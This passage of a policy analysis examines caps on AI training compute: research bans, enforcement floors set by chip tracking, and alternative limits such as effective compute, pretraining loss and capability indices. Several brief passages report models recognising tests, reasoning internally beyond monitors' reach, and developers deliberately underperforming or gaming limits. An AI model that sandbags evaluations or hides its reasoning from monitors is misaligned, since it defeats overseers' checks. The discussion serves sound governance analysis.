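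A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may do. Prohibited work would include training methods that dramatically reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Governments couldn't fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics would remain legal.

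To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations that do similar research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could also search the code for monitored training runs for unapproved techniques, which would be evidence that somebody had broken the ban.

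The proposal has large drawbacks, and its supporters admit many of them. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". The treaty would give up the American lead in AI, and inspections could leak trade and military secrets. A government could abuse its list of researchers. Banning better chips would deny people cheaper, more energy-efficient computing for permitted uses. In the United States, a ban on publication could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government dropped the case that might have decided the question.

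Biology has a more encouraging precedent. In 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Efficiency research is harder to restrict, because a method that reduces the compute needed to train a superintelligence may do the same for a medical model. It is also easy to hide. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined 36 past innovations and showed that many took so little compute that a small group with a few chips could have found them.

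A limit on single runs leaves most of these experiments legal, so a cap's supporters can't count on it to slow the research. They have to choose between restricting research, despite the drawbacks, and accepting a limit that must keep falling at an uncertain rate.

Existing AI models may make the research ban harder to enforce than its drafters expected. MIRI warned that if AI capable of doing AI research spread widely, compliance would be harder to check, and governments would also need the intrusive controls on running models that the treaty is meant to avoid. Scher and colleagues based their plan on the models of 2025, which didn't seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. METR found that AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that the situation Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid is already close.

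## How low a cap can go and still be enforced

If efficiency keeps improving, a cap has to keep falling, and eventually a forbidden training run would be so small that inspectors couldn't tell it from ordinary computing. The lowest cap they can still enforce, called the enforcement floor, depends on how large a cluster could go unnoticed, how fast its chips are and how long anyone would run them.

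### The clusters inspectors can find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into watching the chips in monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding existing chips outside them. They expect only the search for existing chips to become unmanageable as a cap falls. Inspectors watch monitored chips individually, so a smaller forbidden run doesn't make their work much harder. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments can track new ones from the factory.

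Satellite images reveal most data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller ones look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, in which a program recognised every large site but missed all four small ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

At their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours and 10^26 in about four months. Searching for buildings therefore can't enforce MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, or even a cap of 10^26. Enforcing a low cap requires knowing where the chips are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

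MIRI's draft treaty would require every cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored site. MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters that small, but says a 16-H100 cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which might attract attention. That calculation assumes the chips run at full speed. At the 15% to 35% of full speed that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining, the run would take roughly 6 to 13 years.

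Improving methods also make very long runs a poor choice, because someone with a fixed cluster can often finish sooner by waiting for better methods and then doing a shorter run. If the methods can't change during a run, it finishes earliest if it starts once it would take 1 / ln(a) years, where a is the annual efficiency factor. That is 11 months when a is 3 and 3 months when a is 60. In that time, 16 H100s at full speed perform between 1 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Clusters within MIRI's size limit are therefore little threat to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but they could exceed a cap of 10^22.

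A lower cap affects more ordinary computing. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that computing other than AI used more than 80% of data centres' power. AI chips can also run scientific simulations, and a FLOP count doesn't distinguish a simulation from a training run, so inspectors would have to examine the workload itself.

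Consumer graphics cards are even harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that monitoring them could infringe on privacy, but says informants or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone who pooled large numbers of them.

### How soon a capability reaches the floor

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP today. The table shows how many years pass before better methods reduce that requirement to what smaller and smaller clusters can perform at full speed. The last row assumes a consumer card with a tenth of an H100's speed.

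| Compute needed | Hardware that can perform it | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 6 | Factor of 16 | Factor of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 H100s in four months | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s in two years | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s in a week | 10.5 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 × 10^21 FLOP | One consumer card in a year | 11.5 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

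The column for a factor of 6 is the most relevant at first because 6 is the central estimate of frontier progress. AI assistance in research could make the columns for faster progress more realistic.

A cap with a tenfold safety margin is set at a tenth of the compute needed for the capability it is meant to prevent. If both fall sixfold a year, a cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP reaches 10^24 after 2.6 years. If the regulator can't enforce a lower cap, it stays there, and the compute needed for the capability falls to the same level 1.3 years later, or 3.9 years after the start.

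A cap that starts higher leaves more room to lower it. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two from 2025 would forbid only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. But in this example, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would permit the dangerous model from the first day.

### Better chips

As chips become cheaper and more efficient, a small cluster can perform more FLOP, which raises the lowest cap that can be enforced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates that performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year and performance per watt about 1.6-fold. After five years at those rates, a cluster as fast as 16 H100s would cost about $135,000 instead of $500,000 and draw a tenth of the power. By then, a site just below the 10 megawatts that satellites can recognise would hold the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s instead of 10,000.

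If inspectors notice clusters by their power use, the floor rises 1.6-fold a year while the compute that the capability needs falls by a factor of a. The two then meet after

t = ln(R / F) / ln(1.6 × a)

where F is today's floor and R is the compute the capability needs today. With R at 10^27 FLOP and F at 10^24, this takes 4.4 years at a = 3 instead of 6.3, and 3.1 years at a = 6 instead of 3.9. At a = 60 the difference is only about two months, because better methods do almost all the work.

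Chips will keep improving for long enough to raise the lowest enforceable cap. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that the energy efficiency of current kinds of chip could improve about 200-fold, which would take about 11 years at 1.6-fold a year. The physical limit set by the energy needed to erase information is millions of times beyond the efficiency of today's chips. A treaty that froze chip design, as MIRI's draft would, could keep the lowest enforceable cap from rising, but the chips already sold would remain.

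### *The Closing Window*

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks whether governments that don't want to restrain AI today could still do so later. He lists 15 developments that could stop them, including the spread of untracked chips, training across many small sites, and public dependence on AI. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Lowering the cap works only until small clusters that nobody monitors are enough to train dangerous models. If efficiency gains continue unabated, he concludes, control based on compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example when one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

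Control could also fail before then. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to watch far smaller clusters. Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because nobody can reliably prove to a rival state that no copies remain. Barnett also thinks governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, so he advises them to act early.

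He recommends five kinds of preparation:

- Governments should locate existing AI chips, require new ones to report where they are, and encourage small buyers to rent computing from large data centres.
- They should use export controls to keep chip manufacturing in few places.
- They should pay for research into ways of telling training from ordinary use of a model.
- They should make developers report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware.
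- The United States and China should exchange information about their data centres and models.

None of this would stop anyone from training a model. Barnett considers the costs relatively small, though universities and small companies that want their own chips might disagree.

His efficiency argument is sound if the gains continue, but they would have to continue for a long time. The compute needed to train the capability in the example would have to fall about 300,000-fold for one consumer card to be enough. Forethought's *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* reports that Epoch AI measured a hundredfold gain for GPT-2 over three years and found no example of a much larger gain over any period. Methods that save compute mainly in large runs would also help a small cluster less. Training on one consumer card is therefore a distant prospect if efficiency improves threefold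 a year, but only three years away if it improves 60-fold a year.

Small clusters of AI chips are a nearer problem, and governments can do something about them. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that if governments can account for nearly every AI chip, they can enforce a low cap for longer than they could with satellite detection alone. This supports Barnett's first two recommendations in particular, because each year of untracked sales adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.

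### The least compute a capability could need

Compute-based control would remain feasible if dangerous capabilities always needed more compute than a small cluster can supply. Some minimum compute requirement must exist, since no method could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. But researchers have only rough ways to estimate it.

The usual comparison is with the human brain. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second and a person learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, that learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) attributes this estimate to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It happens to equal MIRI's proposed cap. Taken literally, it implies that training methods as efficient as human learning could produce a model with human abilities within the cap.

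Comparisons with the brain have had some success in forecasting AI progress. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, cite a 1976 estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computer vision systems had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the brain that handles sight. At the expected pace of chip progress, closing that gap would take about 40 years, and computer vision did become impressive around 2016. But Moravec compared processing power, not the compute needed for training, and one good forecast doesn't validate the method.

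The estimate for lifetime learning is much less certain. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also assumes 30 years of learning but gets about 10^30 FLOP, a million times more. That implies the brain performs 10^21 FLOP per second instead of 10^15. A factor of a million changes the time a capability takes to reach the floor by more than 12 years at a = 3 and more than 3 years at a = 60.

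The brain may not be close to the minimum either. Forethought compares the brain's roughly 10^14 connections with the 10^9 moments of experience in 30 years. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so by that standard the brain is far too large for its data. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller system trained on more data could match a brain with about 30,000 times less compute, around 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or nine hours on one H100. Forethought calls this a naive extrapolation, since brains may follow a quite different rule.

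Including other possible gains, such as better teaching material, Forethought estimates that the limit of learning efficiency is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain. This estimate is about getting more capability from the same compute. Forethought thinks there may be much less room to reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. As an extreme example, it says nobody could train human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to process one input.

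If better algorithms can still add a lot of capability at a fixed amount of compute, models trained with 10^24 FLOP could eventually go far beyond human abilities, so a cap that stopped falling there wouldn't be safe indefinitely. If the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability can't fall much, training for it may never fit on a few chips, and inspectors could continue to prevent it.

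Gains must slow at some point as they approach a limit. Forethought's model assumes that the returns to research shrink steadily and reach zero at the limit. Applied to a cap, with research effort growing at a constant rate, this gives

x = L × (1 − e^(−g × t / L))

where x is the efficiency gained after t years, in orders of magnitude, L is the total gain possible and g is the initial yearly gain. At an initial factor of 6, g is 0.78. The median limit from Epoch AI's staff poll is about five orders of magnitude, and with L = 5 the capability falls from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP in 5.9 years instead of 3.9. With L = 4 it takes 7.1 years, and with L = 3 or less it never gets there.

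Forethought warns that its assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction. Gains might slow much earlier if further progress requires enormous experiments, or continue at full speed until methods are within a factor of ten of the limit. Knowing that progress must slow eventually is therefore little help in choosing a cap for the next five years.

### What the time is worth

Even if a cap can't last, it delays the dangerous model. Suppose again that the largest run today uses 10^26 FLOP and that runs would otherwise grow fourfold a year. A cap fixed at 10^26 FLOP would delay the model by 14 months at a = 3 and by less than two months at a = 60. A cap that fell to 10^24 FLOP and stayed there would delay it by 5.4 years at a = 3, 3.1 years at a = 6 and 1.3 years at a = 60.

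Scher and colleagues want time for research on making advanced AI safe. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. A global cap that held for three years would give more time than either estimate. They also argue that a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, because regulators in fields such as nuclear power act against risks hundreds of times less likely. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake.

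The comparison is persuasive only if the danger is real. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents did not put the chance that high. Someone who thinks the danger is small has good reason to object to losing years of medical and scientific progress, as well as stronger models that safety researchers could have studied.

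For most measured rates of algorithmic progress, a cap alone provides a few years rather than the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt may need. Those years may still be valuable if governments use them to set up the chip tracking and inspections that a longer halt would need.

Each additional year of delay becomes more burdensome as the cap falls and inspections extend from AI companies to universities and eventually to private computers. A government could stop lowering the cap at 10^24, which would give up about 4 years of further delay at a = 3, 2.6 years at a = 6 and just over a year at a = 60.

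## Measures that could replace a raw compute figure

A cap in FLOP has to keep falling because better methods get more capability out of each operation. Drafters could avoid this by limiting something that already includes the effect of better methods, or something that methods don't affect, such as a company's revenue. But as with compute, developers would need to be able to estimate the replacement before training, and outsiders would need to be able to check it. The comparisons below assume that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold after a rule takes effect.

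### Effective compute

A limit could apply to effective compute, which is the FLOP of a training run multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. Anthropic used this measure for several years to decide when to test its models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it promised new safety tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months in case fine-tuning had improved a model. It tracked effective compute with measures such as prediction error. A 2024 revision kept the fourfold step. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular reports on the risks of its models.

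A trigger set at a fourfold rise in effective compute can be reached through better methods even when training runs stay the same size. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, that takes about nine months. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, it takes about five months. A trigger set at a fourfold rise in raw FLOP would take a year to reach at that rate of compute growth, and runs of constant size would never reach it.

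A model can still improve a lot without triggering the full tests. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in Anthropic's internal test of programming in an existing codebase, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic announced that the new model's effective compute had risen less than fourfold, so the full tests weren't required. A safety rule should probably catch a gain of that size in a practical skill, so either the fourfold threshold was too high or effective compute didn't reflect part of the improvement.

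The result also depends on how a company calculates effective compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters on 20N tokens, the most compute-efficient ratio under Chinchilla scaling. That takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N² FLOP. The developer then trains a model with a third as many parameters on nine times as much text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This takes 360N² FLOP, and the model performs about as well as the first. The developer then trains a third model with 3N parameters on 60N tokens, which takes 1,080N² FLOP, nine times as much as the first model and three times as much as the second.

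Each run uses three times the compute of the one before. If the developer multiplies FLOP by an efficiency factor for its methods, neither step reaches the fourfold increase that would require tests. Yet the third model brings all the gain in capability, and that gain is equivalent to a ninefold rise in well-used compute. A developer that infers effective compute from performance would count the first two models as equal and test the third. This result is more sensible, but it means the regulator is actually limiting performance, and converting performance to FLOP only adds another source of error.

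A company can estimate its efficiency gain before a large run by comparing methods in small runs, although methods that help mainly at scale distort the estimate. To check the estimate, outsiders would need the company's records of those experiments. METR saw such records at Anthropic, but only by working inside the company for eleven weeks. Under a cap that counted efficiency gains, a company would have reason to understate them, because each unreported gain would let it train a larger model.

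### Thresholds relative to other models

The US government briefly adopted a threshold that moved with the best open models, whose weights anyone can download. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required licences for many exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open models, and also closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, since controlling a weaker model achieves little when a foreign buyer can download a better one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would withdraw the framework.

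If training methods became ten times as efficient for everyone, open developers would release a stronger model and the threshold would rise with it. That suits an export rule meant to limit what a closed model adds to what rivals already have. It is a poor way to limit danger, because once an open model can help with a serious attack, the rule no longer covers closed models that are equally dangerous.

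If a cap tied to the best open model applied to open developers too, nobody could train anything better than that model, so the limit would never move. If it exempted them, only open developers would be allowed to train better models, and no government can recall a model once its weights are public.

A reporting threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run does not account for algorithmic progress, so a more efficient developer can match the leader and still fall below the threshold. A regulator can also calculate this threshold only if the developer of the largest run discloses its compute. A threshold based on the best open model is easier to apply because anyone can test that model, but an outsider still needs access to the closed model being compared with it. Either threshold can move while a model is in training, so a developer may not know at the start whether the finished model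 will exceed it.

### Rules for whole companies

California's SB 53 already takes developer size into account by requiring a published safety framework only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 and Anthropic's proposal also use a company's revenue or spending.

Accountants know a company's financial figures, such as yearly research spending, before any training run starts, and listed companies have to publish most of them. A tenfold gain in efficiency doesn't move a large company out of the scope of a rule based on these figures, but such a rule can miss smaller developers. After a tenfold gain, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25, or about $7 million at 2024 prices. That is less than 1% of the $1 billion in yearly research spending that would bring a company under Anthropic's proposal. Rules of this kind determine which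 companies have duties, so they could supplement a compute cap but can't replace it as a way to prevent a capability.

Another rule would limit the total compute each company uses to improve AI. Caps on single training runs leave a company free to use the rest of its chips for experiments, but this limit would cover those too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define the work that such a limit should cover. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on, and under which cutting the compute used for the covered work would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabeled their activities to escape it.

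Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and for giving outsiders access to their models. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities work.

A company-wide compute budget would treat activities that need little computation as negligible. That is reasonable for counting FLOP, but some of the past innovations that Barnett studied took almost no FLOP, so a company with a small budget could still find some important improvements. If efficiency improved tenfold, the same budget would allow ten times as much effective compute. A budget would probably slow efficiency gains more than a cap on single training runs, because it also restricts experiments, but its limit would still have to fall over time.

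### A limit on prediction error

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of its models since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use this measure to set shared limits. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of x means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−x).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | What Pachocki associates with this level |
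|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Not named | Further major abilities that nobody can yet specify |

OpenAI measured these values on its own code, the test it uses most to track progress in pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of OpenAI's oldest models because their training data contained little of it.

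Pachocki prefers log-perplexity partly because researchers have tracked it for years, while benchmarks become useless once models master them. He also believes that surprising abilities mainly emerge from better pretraining, and that reinforcement learning and prompting then draw them out. Log-perplexity also measures how good a model is regardless of whether people or AI systems did the research behind it.

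Pachocki expects AI to speed up that research soon. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 suddenly began solving them one after another. He thinks AI could produce a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's models during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest ones.

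He proposed that developers agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, for example a replacement for current monitoring, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He didn't propose a number for the limit or name anyone to enforce it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the article the most important thing the company had published in a while, but the Hindustan Times questioned whether Anthropic and the developers of open models would accept a shared cap.

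Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki said much the same about past models. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where danger begins, just as a limit of 10^24 FLOP is. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, thezvi, that the jump in mathematical ability may not have come from the lower loss, since most aspects of AI were improving at the same time.

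### Why the limit would follow better algorithms

A loss limit solves one problem that defeats a fixed cap in FLOP. In Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a model's error above the unavoidable minimum is A × C^α, where C is training compute. If methods become more efficient by a factor of a each year, this becomes

error above the minimum = A × (C × a^t)^α

A loss limit fixes the left side of the equation and therefore the effective compute, C × a^t. The FLOP a developer may use in pretraining then fall by the factor a every year, without anyone having to estimate a. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a developer would reach the limit with a tenth of the FLOP. Under a FLOP cap, the developer could instead use the gain to lower its model's error. With the exponent of −0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for modern Transformers, the error above the minimum would fall by about 19%.

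Scaling laws let developers predict approximately when a run will reach the limit. Developers can also measure the loss during pretraining and stop before crossing the limit.

But nobody knows the minimum loss, which is one of the four weaknesses Pachocki lists. Suppose the best current model has a loss of 0.76 and the limit is 0.70. If the minimum is 0.30, reaching the limit takes about 4.5 times as much effective compute at the same exponent. If the minimum is 0.50, it takes about 17 times as much. These figures are only illustrative, because the exponent comes from small models trained on web text. Still, without knowing the minimum, drafters couldn't tell how much progress their limit allowed. Pachocki adds that as models approach the minimum, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

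He also acknowledges that log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about and ignores progress outside pretraining, especially in reasoning. His other concern is that developers use different data and test texts, so their figures aren't comparable.

Losses are hard to compare between companies partly because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one company's method divides a file into 1,000 tokens and another's into 1,250, and each company's model makes a total error of 800 over the file. The models' losses per token are then 0.80 and 0.64, although they predict the file equally well. Dividing the total error by the length of the file in bytes would give both models the same score. Microsoft suggested this measure, known as bits per byte, when it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6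 Sol. The two figures were directly comparable only because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use its test data.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily create a shared test for all the leading companies. That would make the companies' results comparable, but the tester would need access to every model. Inspectors can estimate FLOP, but not loss, from chip records. Rival governments could therefore check each other's compliance with a FLOP cap more easily than with a loss limit.

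### Gaming and unused progress

Companies usually want their models to score well, but a loss limit would give them a reason to make their models score badly. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company prevents its model from ever producing the letter Z. The model would then give the correct token a probability of zero wherever that letter appeared in the test. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its measured loss would be infinite, even though it could be extremely capable.

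An auditor would easily notice this trick, but others would be subtler. A company could train on data that worsens the model's loss in a way that is hard to reverse, or train the model to predict several tokens at once instead of just the next one. Auditors might disagree about whether such a change was cheating or ordinary research. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

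A loss limit also leaves companies with methods and chips they can't fully use. Suppose the limit lasts for a year in which efficiency improves sixfold and the compute available for a single run grows fourfold. A company that then abandoned the limit could immediately train with 24 times the effective compute it had allowed. Under a FLOP cap, the jump would be only fourfold, because developers would already be using the better methods. Thieves or departing employees could also pass the unused methods to a developer outside the agreement.

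Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that the delay is worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would support it much more strongly if it also limited research into pretraining algorithms, but such limits would bring back the problems of MIRI's research ban.

Their most serious doubt is about reinforcement learning. They find it plausible that developers could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone, and that these AIs could then build still smarter systems without breaking a loss limit. They think this is a reason to add other limits while keeping the loss limit.

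### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

His main evidence comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining loss of about 0.904, as IT之家 reports, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss and scored 149. Its 22-point lead over GPT-4o equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace on Epoch's public index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gain, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

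GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a loss limit that tightened gradually would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates roughly how capable a model is at least, but not how capable it might be. This is a strong argument against relying on loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal, which would combine loss with other measurements.

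According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. He warns that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

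Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour are consistent with that concern. The misalignment score fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes such scores harder to interpret. He also concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, where monitors can't read it. That supports Pachocki's case for limiting pretraining.

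Kaplan would combine several measures rather than rely on a loss limit alone. Companies would track loss, the finished model's capability score (such as the ECI), its results on direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors based at each company would check the figures for models that the public can't use. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would also wait before using it to develop stronger AI.

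Limiting two measures would have closed the gap that Kaplan found. A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.88 or a capability index score above 145 would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876 and a score of 137, would have crossed only the loss limit, and o3, with a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149, only the capability limit.

Pretraining loss reflects improvements in architecture, training recipes and pretraining data that a FLOP limit misses. A FLOP limit that includes post-training restricts reinforcement learning, but a limit on pretraining loss does not. Neither measure covers gains from longer reasoning at the time of use, tools such as web search, or better prompting.

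### Capability indices as limits

Capability scores include most of these gains, provided the testers give the model the same tools and reasoning time that users would. A tenfold improvement in training efficiency wouldn't weaken a limit based on these scores, because the limit applies to the finished model's abilities, however its developer achieved them. But nobody knows the score until the model exists. A developer could forecast it from earlier models, but the forecast would miss the surprising abilities that Pachocki describes.

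A limit also needs a more precise measurement than a trend does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an uncertainty interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If the limit were 155, the regulator couldn't tell whether the model exceeded it. The interval is almost seven points wide, which is about half a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

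The rule would also have to specify one version of the index. Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* how Epoch has since changed its statistical method to get better estimates of uncertainty. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced its own version, which combines internal and public benchmarks, in the safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Because the method can score a model on any subset of the benchmarks, a developer under a legal limit could choose the tests on which its model did worst.

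*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, argues that neither the ECI nor prediction error has natural units, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the gap in intelligence between 85 and 100 isn't the same as the gap between 115 and 130. This matters little for a single limit, which only has to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones, but if a series of limits rose by equal steps, some steps would allow much larger gains than others.

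The benchmarks are also becoming too easy. In the ECI's formula, a model far above the difficulty of every benchmark scores close to 100% on all of them, so testers would know its minimum capability but couldn't show that it was below a limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, warns that AI companies are close to this situation, although their safety policies rely on showing that a model's risk is below some level. The post suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. Kinniment and colleagues have the same difficulty with the abilities that matter most for AI research.

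Companies could also make their models underperform on purpose, for example by postponing some post-training until after the official test. Placing auditors inside the companies, as Kaplan proposes, would make this harder, but the auditors would have to stay after the test because a developer can keep improving a model for months.

| Measure | What it measures | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | After a tenfold gain in efficiency |
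|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP | Arithmetic used in training | Yes | Yes, from chips and running time | The limit allows ten times as much effective compute |
| Effective compute | FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date | Roughly, from small runs | Only with the company's private records | Permitted FLOP fall tenfold, if the company reports the gain |
| Share of the largest run | FLOP compared with the largest run so far | Yes, but the threshold can move during training | Only if developers disclose their compute | Unchanged in FLOP, so efficient models fall below it |
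| Comparison with the best open model | Ability or compute compared with a model anyone can download | Not reliably | Partly; closed models require access | The threshold rises as open models improve |
| Revenue or research spending | Size of the company | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Large companies stay covered, and small efficient ones stay outside |
| Compute budget for capabilities work | A company's total FLOP for improving AI | Yes | Partly; auditors have to classify the work | The same budget buys ten times as much effective compute |
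| Pretraining loss | Error in predicting unseen text | Roughly, and developers can measure it during pretraining | Only with access to the model | Permitted pretraining FLOP fall about tenfold, but gains from reinforcement learning escape |
| Capability index | Combined benchmark scores of the finished model | No | With access to the model, while the benchmarks are still hard enough | The limit stays at the same capability |
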